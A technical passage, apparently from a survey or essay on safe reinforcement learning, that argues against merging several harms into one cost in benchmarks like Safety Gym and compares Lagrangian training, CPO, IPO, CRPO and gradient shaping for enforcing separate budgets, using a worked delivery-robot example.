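The same paper defines a CMDP with any number of costs, each with its own threshold, and leaves the choice of constraints to the designer. It then states that "we fold all safety requirements into a single constraint" and gives no reason. Ray and colleagues come closest to giving one when they defend a different choice, using the average cost over training to measure safety. They argue that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. This is reasonable if the harms are about equally bad, but nobody has said how bad it is for the simulated robot to touch a vase. Convenience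 is another plausible motive, since a single cost gives one limit and one violation score per environment when comparing five algorithms across 18 environments.

The argument for constraints in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the release, also counts against merging the harms. The post gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and lets training adjust the fine per collision, rather than fixing the fine in advance. With the merged cost, training still adjusts the fine, but every unsafe step incurs the same one. The designer has therefore weighted a collision and a wrong button press equally, without choosing an acceptable rate for either.

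Ray and colleagues also expect a cost function to transfer between tasks more easily than a reward. For example, a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. But a cost for pressing wrong buttons makes sense only in the Button task, so an aggregate cost that includes it transfers less easily.

### An episode with two kinds of contact

Suppose that in one episode of the Button task a robot touches a gremlin on 20 steps and presses a wrong button on 15, and that on 10 of those steps it does both. Suppose also that it enters no hazards. The sum of the costs is 35, but the indicator counts each step once, for a total of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25. Three other episodes have the same total:

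| Episode | Gremlin steps | Wrong-button steps | Steps with both | Sum | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

A policy that produced any one of these episodes every time would reach the cost limit exactly. If the gremlins stood for people, an operator would care a great deal whether the robot behaved as in episode 2 or episode 3, but the total cost is the same for both.

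The indicator does guarantee something about each harm. When the separate costs are 0 or 1, it is never smaller than any one of them and never larger than their sum. If J_any is the expected number of steps with at least one harm, then

max J_i ≤ J_any ≤ Σ J_i.

A limit of 25 on J_any therefore keeps each harm to an average of at most 25 steps per episode. An operator who wanted an average of at most one step of gremlin contact per episode could lower the limit to 1, but this would also hold wrong button presses to the same average.

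Episode 4 shows that once a step contains one harm, a second harm in the same step adds nothing to the indicator cost. A weighted sum or separate budgets would count both. In the level 2 Goal task, a robot that spends 20 steps crossing a hazard can push a vase along for all 20 without using any more of its limit. If pushing the vase aside saves time, the best policy under the indicator may do so inside the hazard and steer around vases everywhere else. How often this happens depends on how close the hazards and vases are to each other.

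By default, each separate cost in Safety Gym is an indicator, so severity is lost before the simulator combines the costs. Brushing against a gremlin costs 1 for that step, and so does hitting it at full speed. Besides separate budgets, the designer would need either a cost that grows with the force of the impact or a second indicator for hard impacts with its own smaller budget. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* takes an approach close to the second option. It uses only indicator costs, because they are easy to specify, but enforces several constraints. It also warns that the usual Lagrangian method can become unstable with several constraints.

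### Results from 2019

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that ignored the costs in these tests. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty for the cost and adjust the penalty's multiplier during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), published in 2017, calculates a new penalty at every update by solving a small constrained problem. Training lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo, with three random seeds per environment.

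The scores below are averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO. The second column shows how far the final policy exceeded the limit of 25, and the third shows the share of unsafe steps across all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
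| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but gave up at least two-thirds of the return, while CPO kept most of the return but went well over the limit. This overshoot contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, and Ray and colleagues attributed it to approximation errors in the algorithm. They had tuned each method by hand and cautioned that better settings might exist.

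Some of the low costs reflect robots that achieved very little. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned none of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5%, although the unconstrained methods had learned to walk well. At level 2, where unsafe elements are dense, the two Lagrangian methods earned 13% and 15%.

These results give little information about individual harms. In the level 1 Goal and Push environments, hazards are the only harm with a cost, so the cost measures hazards. In the other twelve environments, almost any mix of harms could produce the same cost. Suppose that an unconstrained robot spends 80 steps per episode in hazards and 20 touching vases, with no overlap, and that training reduces the hazard steps to 5 and leaves the vase steps at 20. The cost falls by 75% and meets the limit of 25, but the vases are no safer. The separate costs would show this, and experimenters can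 record them without changing the training. The example in the code's README file, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, prints a cost for hazards next to the total.

### Long violations and short ones

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected cost treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. They illustrate this with two simulated paths that have similar total costs. One stays inside a forbidden zone for 8 steps in a row, while the other repeatedly touches the edge but never stays for more than 3 steps. They consider the first path more harmful and also less useful for learning, because the second gives the agent more information about where the boundary lies.

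Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). An algorithm collects experience in batches of one or more episodes. For each episode τ, let m_τ be the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and l_τ the length of the episode. The score of a batch D is that of its worst episode,

MCC_D = max over τ in D of m_τ / l_τ,

and EMCC is the expected value of this score over the batches in training. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training and average only the worst 10% of batches. A value of 0.5 then means that in those batches the longest violation took up half an episode on average.

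They tested five algorithms on Circle2D, a simple navigation task of their own with four levels of difficulty, and on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO incurred a cost on 11% of training steps, and so did WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst episodes. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which means WCSAC's unsafe steps came in much longer stretches.

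Other comparisons are less reliable because the algorithms used batches of different sizes. On SafetyPointCircle1, where the robot must not cross a wall, TRPO-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.77 in the middle third of training. SAC-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.26, even though it incurred costs about twice as often over training as a whole. TRPO-Lagrangian's batches held 20 episodes, while SAC-Lagrangian collects one episode at a time and reuses old experience. Eckel and colleagues take the lower score as evidence that SAC-Lagrangian explored more safely, but batch size also affects the score, because the worst of 20 episodes tends to be worse than a single one. If one episode in a hundred contains a long violation, about 18% of 20-episode batches include one, so every batch in the worst tenth does. With single-episode batches, only a tenth of the batches in the worst tenth include one. This problem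 does not affect the Circle2D comparison, where CPO had the larger batches and still scored lower.

A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. On level 2 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive through the forbidden zone by the shortest route. Its final policy incurred a cost on 9 of 50 steps, against a limit of 5, and its EMCC in the last third of training was 0.18, exactly 9/50 and the lowest of the five. Eckel and colleagues advise reading EMCC together with the expected cost, which reveals such cases.

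Their objection concerns severity, but EMCC measures only duration. A collision that lasts one step in a 1,000-step episode adds at most 0.001 to the score, however much damage it does, while a robot that stands in a hazard for 500 steps scores 0.5. EMCC also doesn't separate kinds of harm. With a merged cost, five steps in a hazard followed immediately by five steps against a vase would count as one run of ten. This problem didn't arise in the test tasks, because each had only one kind of harm (a forbidden zone, a wall, hazards or excessive speed). Computing EMCC from each harm's separate cost would add information about duration that an expected cost lacks.

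### Later benchmarks

OpenAI has archived the Safety Gym code, and other groups have built successors. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, combined four robots and four tasks into 16 environments, each with one cost and one limit. In the Run tasks, a robot incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or going too fast. A primal-dual algorithm finished the drone's Run task with a cost 5.72 times the limit, but that figure does not show whether the drone was flying too fast or out of bounds. Other researchers have since rebuilt tasks of this kind with separate costs for speed and boundary crossings. Gronauer's results agreed with Safety Gym's on the choice of algorithm, since TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier beat CPO and two other constrained methods on 10 of the 16 tasks.

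*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym and added robots, speed limits, camera-based tasks, teams of agents and a library of 16 algorithms. Its definition of the problem allows any number of costs, but its results compare a single cost with a limit of 25. In one task, a robotic hand must keep three finger joints within set ranges. The cost is 1 if any joint leaves its range, whether one joint does or all three. The software also makes the merged cost more prominent than Safety Gym did. Safety Gym placed it in a dictionary next to the separate costs, whereas Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* shows each step returning one cost value directly, which the user's program adds up over the episode. Separate costs can still be used, as in the CarGoal2 experiments by Moghimi and Ávila Pires.

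Other simulators differ in how much they merge costs. MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes a default cost of 1.0 for crashing into another vehicle and a single field for the step's cost. MASA's *Cost Function* documents a library that labels what is true in a state and then converts the set of labels into one number. A designer could therefore assign two simultaneous harms a higher cost than either alone, but the result is still a single cost. PowerZoo's *Reward and Cost Split*, which covers simulated power systems, comes closer to separate budgets because it gives each cost c_k its own limit d_k. It discounts both reward and cost.

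The same default appears in language model training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), several of whom also worked on Safety-Gymnasium, trained one cost model over many categories of harm in *Safe RLHF*, a method for fine-tuning language models on human feedback. Ji and colleagues cite *Safe RLHF* as evidence that safe reinforcement learning can make language models less toxic. But with one limit on that single cost, training can't set a much smaller budget for instructions that help someone build a weapon than for insults. Separate budgets would require a cost estimate for each category, and training would have to enforce several limits at once.

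## Four training algorithms that accept several budgets

Enforcing several limits at once requires no new theory. Lagrangian training, Constrained Policy Optimization, Interior-point Policy Optimization and CRPO all accept a separate budget for each harm, although researchers have mostly tested them with a single cost. They differ in how they change the policy when it exceeds a budget. The delivery robot, with budgets of 100 scuffs and 0.1 collisions per 1,000 trips, is a simple enough example to work through by hand.

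### Lagrangian training: one price per harm

Lagrangian training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the reward minus the priced harms, r − Σ λ_i c_i, and then adjusts every price:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η(J_i − d_i)),

where η is a step size. Kushwaha and colleagues derive this rule from the Lagrangian. For given prices, take the highest value of L that any policy can reach. The slope of that value in the direction of λ_i is d_i − J_i, so moving λ_i by a multiple of J_i − d_i goes downhill, towards the optimal prices. If no policy can meet a budget, its price rises without limit.

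Suppose η is 0.5 and both penalties start at zero. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the robot always finds the best route under the current penalties and takes it for a whole batch of 1,000 trips. It first takes route C, which causes 10 scuffs (90 under budget) and 2 collisions (1.9 over). The update would push the scuff penalty below zero, so it stays at zero, while the collision penalty rises to 0.95. Route C is then worth 10 − 2 × 0.95 = 8.1 per trip, still slightly more than route B at 8. A second batch on C raises the collision penalty to 1.9 and leaves the scuff penalty at zero. Route C is now worth 6.2, so the robot leaves the staff area.

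With a single multiplier, the outcome depends on the weights. With equal weights, route C is far under the limit, so the multiplier stays at zero and the robot stays on C. With a weight of 1,000 per collision and D = 200, route C is over the limit, so the multiplier rises. This also raises the penalty on scuffs, although the robot is making only a tenth of the scuffs it is allowed. Once the higher multiplier makes the robot switch to route B, the aggregated cost is exactly 200, so the multiplier stops changing even though scuffs are at twice their budget.

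Separate prices bring a difficulty of their own, which appears in the third batch:

| Batch | Scuff price | Collision price | Best route | Scuffs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | C | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 | C | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.9 | B | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.85 | C | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | C | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.75 | B | 200 | 0 |

Route B goes 100 scuffs over budget, and half of that excess raises the penalty per scuff to 50, which is 3,000 times the right value of 1/60. With a penalty that high, the robot takes the route with the fewest scuffs, which goes through the staff area. The cycle repeats for about forty batches, with two batches in three on route C. This happens because both harms share a step size although their costs differ by orders of magnitude.

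With step sizes of 0.00005 for scuffs and 0.5 for collisions, the Lagrange multiplier for scuffs stays near 1/60 and the one for collisions settles into a range of about 2.5 to 3.6. The robot takes route C on one batch in twenty and divides the rest between A and B, so its long-run average matches the best policy of 50.3% A, 44.7% B and 5% C. But each batch uses a single route. If the operator stops training and deploys the current policy, the robot will take the same route on every trip, and with bad luck that route will be C.

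A neural network moves only part of the way towards the best response at each update, but its costs swing too. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) used Lagrangian training as a baseline in *Constrained Policy Optimization* and found that it often over-corrected or under-corrected. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. It roughly kept to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its return.

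Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports a remedy from control engineering. The standard rule adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Adding a term proportional to the current violation damps the oscillations, and a term for how fast the cost is rising can prevent overshoot. The thesis tests this PID Lagrangian method on Safety Gym tasks with one cost limit each. With several harms, each Lagrange multiplier would need its own settings for these terms, for the same reason that scuffs and collisions needed different step sizes.

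### A task that no fixed weights can solve

Fixing the weights instead of letting them keep changing can fail whatever values are chosen, as it does in the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. The agent needs to spend a third of its time in each of two regions, R_1 and R_2, and should spend the rest in a third place, R_0. From R_0 it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to R_0. Choosing each of the two permitted actions with probability 1/2 solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

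Suppose a step at R_0 earns a reward of 1 and steps in R_1 and R_2 earn λ_1 and λ_2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R_0 as often as it can, which is half the time. That leaves half the steps for the two regions, but their requirements add up to two-thirds, so at least one requirement fails. If λ_1 is above 1 and above λ_2, the agent stays in R_1 permanently. If λ_2 is above 1 and above λ_1, it stays in R_2. Setting both weights to 1 produces the tie described earlier, which gives the agent no guidance.

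Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call their remedy state augmentation because it adds the multipliers to the state that the agent observes. The multipliers start at zero and change after each short stretch of steps while the agent works, and the agent switches to the behaviour it has already learned for the new values. Each multiplier tracks how far behind the agent is on one requirement. Because it can't fall below zero, a long period of meeting the requirement can offset later violations only to a limited extent.

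In a run of 1,000 stretches of ten steps, the agent's probability of staying in R_1 jumped between 0 and 1 and never settled at 1/2, but on average the agent spent a third of its time there. Ordinary Lagrangian training on the same problem also kept switching, but more slowly. The agent had to relearn the behaviour each time, so its policy changed about 8,000 stretches after the multiplier crossed 1, and the shortfall grew in the meantime. Another option is to average all the policies from a training run, but with neural networks this would require storing every version, because averaging the parameters does not average the behaviour.

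Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested four requirements at once. An agent moving in a square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements, and the regions with larger required shares had higher average multipliers. This does test separate constraints, but the test is easy because the required shares add up to only half of the agent's time and the task had no other reward to draw the agent elsewhere.

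The guarantee is awkward for harms because it concerns long-run averages, and a delivery robot that follows it will send whole batches of trips through the staff area. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes two newer schemes in which the state instead includes a running balance for the constraint. One, from 2022, is meant to keep every run within the limit, so it sets the reward to minus infinity once the balance is overdrawn. The 2026 method changes the reward only by bounded amounts, which makes it possible to prove how quickly reward losses and violations shrink. Averaging is good enough for minor harms such as scuffs, but the infinite penalty is better suited to catastrophes.

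### Constrained Policy Optimization: one row per budget

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates its prices afresh at every update. It looks for the best policy inside a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy. Close to the current policy, reward and costs change almost linearly with the parameters of the network. Write Δ for the change in parameters, g for the gradient of the reward, b_i for the gradient of J_i, and e_i = J_i − d_i for the excess over budget i. The update then solves

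maximise g·Δ subject to e_i + b_i·Δ ≤ 0 for every i, and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The matrix H measures how much a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities, and δ sets the size of the trust region. Each budget adds its own constraint, as in the linear programme for small problems.

Suppose that the delivery robot takes route B on 20% of its trips and route C on 5%, so that it makes 55.5 scuffs and uses exactly its whole collision budget. Let the parameters be these two fractions, and let the trust region allow the pair to move a distance of at most 0.1. The rows are

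180Δb − 10Δc ≤ 44.5 for scuffs, and 2Δc ≤ 0 for collisions,

and the reward changes by 3Δb + 5Δc. The best step raises route B's share to 30% and leaves C at 5%. With one merged cost (weight 100 per collision, D = 110), the only row is 180Δb + 190Δc ≤ 44.5. The steepest step for reward satisfies that row, and it takes route C's share from 5% to 13.6%. One update raises the collision rate from 0.1 to 0.27 because the robot had scuffs to spare.

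For a network with thousands of parameters, Achiam and colleagues solve the dual problem instead, whose only unknowns are the prices: one λ_i per budget and one multiplier, ν, for the trust region. With q = g − Σ λ_i b_i, the dual is to maximise

−qᵀH⁻¹q / (2ν) + Σ λ_i e_i − νδ

over non-negative prices, and the step is then Δ = H⁻¹q / ν. (The paper prints the last term as half this size, which doesn't match the factor ½ in its own trust region.) Two budgets mean three unknowns, whatever the size of the network. In the example, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, and the solution is λ_1 = 0, λ_2 = 2.5 and ν = 30. The collision price comes close to its final value of 2.58 in a single update, with no learning rate to tune.

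The linear approximation is inexact for a neural network, so CPO shortens the step until sample estimates satisfy the constraints. Achiam and colleagues also prove that, for the idealised update before linearisation, each cost exceeds its budget by at most √(2δ) γ A_i / (1 − γ)², where A_i is the largest change, over all states, that the new policy's choice of action makes to the expected total of harm i. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 1,400 A_i. It applies to each harm separately, but it is a weak guarantee for a catastrophe with a tiny budget.

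Sometimes no step inside the trust region satisfies all the rows. Training then has an infeasible start, and CPO switches to a recovery step that ignores the reward:

Δ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b.

This is the largest permitted step in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The formula contains a single gradient b, so it doesn't cover the case where several budgets are broken. The general update accepts any number of constraints, but Achiam and colleagues say their experiments have only one, and the pseudocode and the closed-form solution of the dual are also for one constraint. Wachi and colleagues list CPO under a formulation with one cost and one threshold.

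Those experiments covered five combinations of robot and task, with a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The tasks were running in a circle and gathering apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to its limit, and almost exactly on it in the simpler tasks. The results from Safety Gym two years later were much less favourable. Achiam writes in his thesis that the benchmark revealed the limits of CPO and prompted the move back to Lagrangian methods. Both sets of experiments used only one cost, so they don't show how CPO behaves with several budgets.

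### Interior-point Policy Optimization: one barrier per budget

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, replaced the rows with penalties that grow steeply near each limit. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) starts from the objective of PPO, which discourages large changes of policy in one update, and adds a logarithmic barrier for every budget:

Σ log(d_i − J_i) / t.

As J_i approaches d_i from below, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. Larger values of the setting t make this fall sharper, leaving the objective almost unchanged until the policy is very close to the limit.

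Taking the gradient shows what the barrier does to each harm. It charges a price of

λ_i = 1 / (t(d_i − J_i)),

which depends only on how much of budget i is left. With t = 20, a delivery robot at 10 scuffs and 0.09 collisions pays about 0.0006 per scuff and 5 per collision. Spare scuffs can't make collisions any cheaper.

At the best mix under the barriers, the prices must equal the 1/60 and 31/12 from before. With t = 20, this leaves 3 scuffs and 0.019 collisions unused, so the robot makes 97 scuffs and 0.081 collisions and earns 6.49 per trip instead of 6.59. The scuff and collision barriers each lower the reward by 1/t = 0.05. The total loss of 0.10 agrees with the theorem of Liu and colleagues that the reward falls short of the best possible by at most m/t for m constraints. Their proof treats any point with zero gradient as a global optimum, which is correct for a convex problem such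 as the mix of routes but not guaranteed for a neural network.

The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so training has to start from a policy whose costs are strictly below every budget. *CSPO* (2026), which restates the method, defines the barrier only for policies inside the limits and warns that a larger t makes the gradients steeper near those limits. The tests in the 2019 paper seem to break this requirement. In the apple-gathering task, a randomly initialised policy hit about 0.8 bombs per episode, while the main test set the limit at 0.1. The pseudocode has no step for a policy that starts over the limit, so anyone who reimplements IPO will have to add one.

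To test several constraints, Liu and colleagues added mines to the same task, with a cost of 1 per mine, as for bombs. Both budgets are averages per episode:

| Setting | Bombs | Bomb budget | Mines | Mine budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.1 |

Averaged over ten training runs, IPO met both budgets in all three settings and still gathered many apples. This shows that two barriers can be used together, but a merged budget would probably have led to much the same behaviour. Bombs and mines differ in name only, and their budgets are nearly proportional to their numbers, so a robot that avoids everything except apples meets both budgets. The test also didn't compare IPO with any other algorithm.

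Another result is more useful to someone worried about catastrophes. With the bomb limit loosened to 1, IPO settled at about 0.25 bombs per episode and CPO at about 1, and both earned almost the same reward as their unconstrained counterparts. IPO's penalty is never zero, even far below the limit, so the agent keeps avoiding bombs when doing so loses little reward. CPO's constraint has no effect until a single update could reach the limit.

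### CRPO: one violated cost at a time

The fourth algorithm, Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) introduced, uses no Lagrange multipliers. At each update, it estimates all the costs and checks whether J_i ≤ d_i + ε for every i, where ε is a tolerance. If all the costs pass, it takes one step to raise the reward and adds the current policy to a list. Otherwise it picks any cost that failed and takes one step to lower it. At the end it returns a policy chosen at random from the list.

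Each step uses an ordinary reinforcement learning update, such as TRPO, and the starting policy doesn't have to meet any of the budgets. The list has a practical safety advantage because each policy on it has individually passed all the checks, within the tolerance and the accuracy of the estimates. In Lagrangian training, a run can meet its budgets on average even if every second policy breaks one.

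When CRPO updates the policy to lower one cost, the update doesn't account for the others. Suppose the delivery robot takes route B on half its trips and route C on 5%, which gives 109.5 scuffs and 0.1 collisions. Only scuffs are over budget. A step of length 0.1 in the direction that reduces scuffs fastest cuts them to 91.5, but it also moves a few trips to route C, which raises collisions to 0.111. If the tolerance is small, the next update brings collisions back down. When several costs are over budget, the theory allows CRPO to lower any one of them, so a designer can make it reduce the most serious harm first.

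The tolerance needs the same care as the step size in Lagrangian training. Xu and colleagues use a single ε for all the costs and set it to 0.5 in their experiments. For the delivery robot, that would raise the scuff limit from 100 to 100.5 and the collision limit from 0.1 to 0.6, six times the budget. Dividing each cost by its budget beforehand would avoid this.

Their main theorem says that, with high probability, after T updates both the loss of reward and the violation of every budget are at most of order

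√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The tolerance has to shrink at the same rate. In outline, the proof shows that either many policies pass the checks, in which case their average is close to optimal, or the few that pass are already at least as good as the best feasible policy. Halving the bound takes four times as many updates. For neural networks, the best bound on violations that Xu and colleagues cite for Lagrangian training shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many. Both figures are upper limits, and actual training may be faster. The neural-network version also has an error that depends on the width m of the network and shrinks as m^(−1/8), so halving that part takes a network 256 times as wide.

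The experiments used two small control tasks with two costs each. In Cartpole, the agent earns a reward for every step it balances a pole on a cart. It incurs one cost for entering any of five forbidden strips of track and another for letting the pole lean more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm up to a target height, and each link has its own cost for pushing in a prohibited direction. Over ten random seeds, CRPO brought the costs below their limits sooner than Lagrangian training and then kept them almost exactly at the limits. The Lagrangian runs also ended within the limits, but with less reward and less stable costs.

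To make the comparison fair, Xu and colleagues tried several step sizes for the baseline's multipliers. The best was 0.005 for Cartpole and 0.0005 for Acrobot, which shows how much tuning the method needs. CRPO's learning curves on Acrobot barely changed for tolerances between 0.5 and 10. Xu and colleagues did not compare CRPO with CPO or IPO.

### Estimating a harm that almost never happens

All four algorithms need an estimate of every J_i, and that estimate is poor for a catastrophe. A delivery robot that exactly meets its collision budget completes about 90% of its batches of 1,000 trips without hitting anyone. At twice the budget, it still completes 82% without a collision. When a collision occurs, a simple count for that batch gives a rate of one collision per batch, which is ten times the budget.

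Lagrangian training handles this best because its multipliers accumulate evidence over many batches. In IPO, the same batch makes the logarithm undefined. CPO may respond with a recovery step, and CRPO with a step that ignores the reward, even though the policy was within its budget. In the many batches without a collision, all three would treat a policy at twice the budget as safe. Larger batches help, as do learned estimates that pool experience from earlier batches. Achiam and colleagues added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost itself, so the algorithm gets a signal before any harm happens. They did this for one cost, but it could be done for each harm separately.

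Merging the costs would make the estimate worse. Each batch has around 100 scuffs, and that count varies by about 10 through chance alone, so with equal weights a difference of one collision would be too small to detect.

### The four algorithms compared

None of the tests with several constraints combined a minor harm with a catastrophic one. The bombs and mines were equally bad, and each cost in Cartpole and Acrobot was 1 per offending step. The tests therefore show that the algorithms can handle several limits, but not how they perform when the budgets differ by a factor of a thousand.

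| Algorithm | How it keeps harms apart | If the first policy breaks a budget | Tests with several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | A price per harm, carried over from update to update | The price rises until the cost falls | Cartpole and Acrobot, two costs each; four monitored regions with state augmentation |
| CPO | A row per harm in every update, with new prices each time | A recovery step, defined for one constraint | None in the 2017 paper |
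| IPO | A barrier per harm, with a price set by the remaining budget | The barrier is undefined | Bombs and mines in three settings |
| CRPO | A separate check per harm, and steps that lower one cost at a time | It lowers violated costs until all pass | Cartpole and Acrobot, two costs each |

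## Robots with a boundary, a top speed and a minimum speed

A single change in how a robot moves often affects several harms. A car that slows down is less likely to leave its lane or hit something, but it may hold up the traffic behind it. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies how such links affect training when each harm has its own budget.

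The tasks come from Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, but have two or three costs instead of one. In the Circle tasks, a ball, a car or a drone earns reward for following a circular path. The Goal tasks, familiar from Safety Gym, use a point robot or a car. Each cost is 1 on every step that violates its constraint and 0 otherwise. The robot incurs the boundary cost when it crosses a boundary or hits an obstacle, and the top-speed cost when it exceeds an upper speed limit. The harder versions add a minimum-speed cost, which it incurs when it drops below a lower limit.

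Yao and colleagues expected the boundary and top-speed constraints to overlap, because a fast robot is more likely to run out of bounds. They expected the two speed constraints to conflict.

### Overlap and conflict as angles

The gradient b_i points in the direction in which J_i rises fastest. Two gradients can be compared by their cosine similarity,

cos(b_i, b_j) = b_i·b_j / (‖b_i‖ ‖b_j‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The designer sets two thresholds, κ and σ. Constraints are redundant if the cosine is at least κ, and conflicting if it is at most −σ.

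Suppose a car's boundary crossings rise by 4 per unit of speed and by 3 per unit of steering width, while its top-speed cost depends only on speed. The gradients point along (4, 3) and (1, 0), so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8 and the constraints overlap heavily. For the delivery robot, the gradients are (180, −10) for scuffs and (0, 2) for collisions. Their cosine is −0.06, so those constraints are almost independent.

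The two speed limits are a less simple case. Suppose that a robot's speed varies from step to step around an average m, with a normal distribution of standard deviation s, and that training can adjust both numbers. The limits are 1 and 2 metres per second. With m = 1.5 and s = 1, the robot is too slow on 31% of steps and too fast on another 31%. Raising m makes slow steps rarer and fast steps more common, while raising s makes both more common. In the coordinates (m, s), the gradients are proportional to (−1, 0.5) for slow steps and (1, 0.5) for fast ones, and the cosine is

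(−1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.25 = −0.6.

With σ = 0.5, for example, these constraints conflict, yet the robot could meet both by driving at a steady 1.5 metres per second. At s = 0.25, the gradients are proportional to (−1, 2) and (1, 2), and the cosine between them is +0.6, although the limits haven't changed.

The cosine also depends on how the network stores the policy. If it stores the logarithm of s, as many do, the cosine stays at −0.6 for every s. Two programs can therefore produce identical behaviour while only one has a cosine that indicates a conflict between the constraints. Because the cosine describes one network at one moment of training, it is a poor guide to whether two harms conflict in general. CPO doesn't have this problem, because its matrix H measures how far the action probabilities move.

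### Four ways to combine the penalties

In Lagrangian training, the gradient of the total penalty is Σ w_i λ_i b_i. Yao and colleagues compare four rules for choosing the factors w_i, which are separate from the weights in an aggregated cost. Each harm has its own budget and multiplier λ_i under all four rules, so the experiments compare ways of enforcing separate budgets.

Equal weighting sets every w_i to 1, which is ordinary Lagrangian training. It can make the robot needlessly cautious when constraints overlap. If two constraints are nearly identical, both multipliers rise whenever the robot breaks them, so the total penalty grows twice as fast as it would for one, as if the step size had been doubled.

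The random-choice baseline picks one of the N constraints at random at each update, gives it a factor of 1 and ignores the others. Yao and colleagues label this baseline "CRPO", but it is a modified version that uses Lagrange multipliers, which the original CRPO does not. Poor results for the baseline are therefore not evidence against the original.

The worst-violation rule, called Min-Max, penalises only the constraint with the largest excess J_i − d_i. As written, the rule doesn't divide the excess by the budget. Suppose the delivery robot takes route B on 52% of its trips and route C on 40%, which gives 110 scuffs and 0.8 collisions. The excess is 10 for scuffs and 0.7 for collisions, so the rule penalises scuffs, which are 10% over budget, but not collisions, which are at eight times their budget.

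Gradient shaping is the method that Yao and colleagues propose. Each update has four steps:

1. Put the constraints in random order and keep the first.
2. Go through the rest in that order. Keep a constraint only if its cosine with every constraint already kept lies between −σ and κ.
3. Pick one of the kept constraints at random, with equal probabilities.
4. Multiply its gradient λ_i b_i by the number of constraints kept, divided by N, and use the result as the entire cost gradient.

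Suppose the top-speed constraint overlaps with the boundary constraint and conflicts with the minimum-speed constraint, and boundary and minimum speed are independent of each other. In two of the six possible random orders, top speed comes first, so the rule keeps only top speed and applies a factor of 1/3. In the other four, the rule drops top speed, keeps boundary and minimum speed, and applies a factor of 2/3 to whichever of the two it picks. Over many updates, the average factor is 1/9 for top speed and 2/9 for each of the other two constraints. Random choice would give all three an average of 1/3, and equal weighting would give them 1.

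In general, a constraint's average factor under gradient shaping is the probability that the rule keeps that constraint, divided by N. With the same policy and multipliers, gradient shaping therefore never penalises a harm more, on average, than random choice does.

### Results with two and three constraints

Yao and colleagues combined each rule with Lagrangian versions of four standard algorithms, PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG. They trained with five random seeds and averaged over 20 episodes. They measured safety by the worst normalised cost, which is the largest ratio J_i/d_i. A value of at most 1 means the robot met every budget. The table shows the reward, then the worst normalised cost, both averaged over the four algorithms.

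| Task | Gradient shaping | Equal weighting | Random choice | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle, three constraints | 293; 0.77 | 164; 1.68 | 504; 2.92 | 99; 1.81 |
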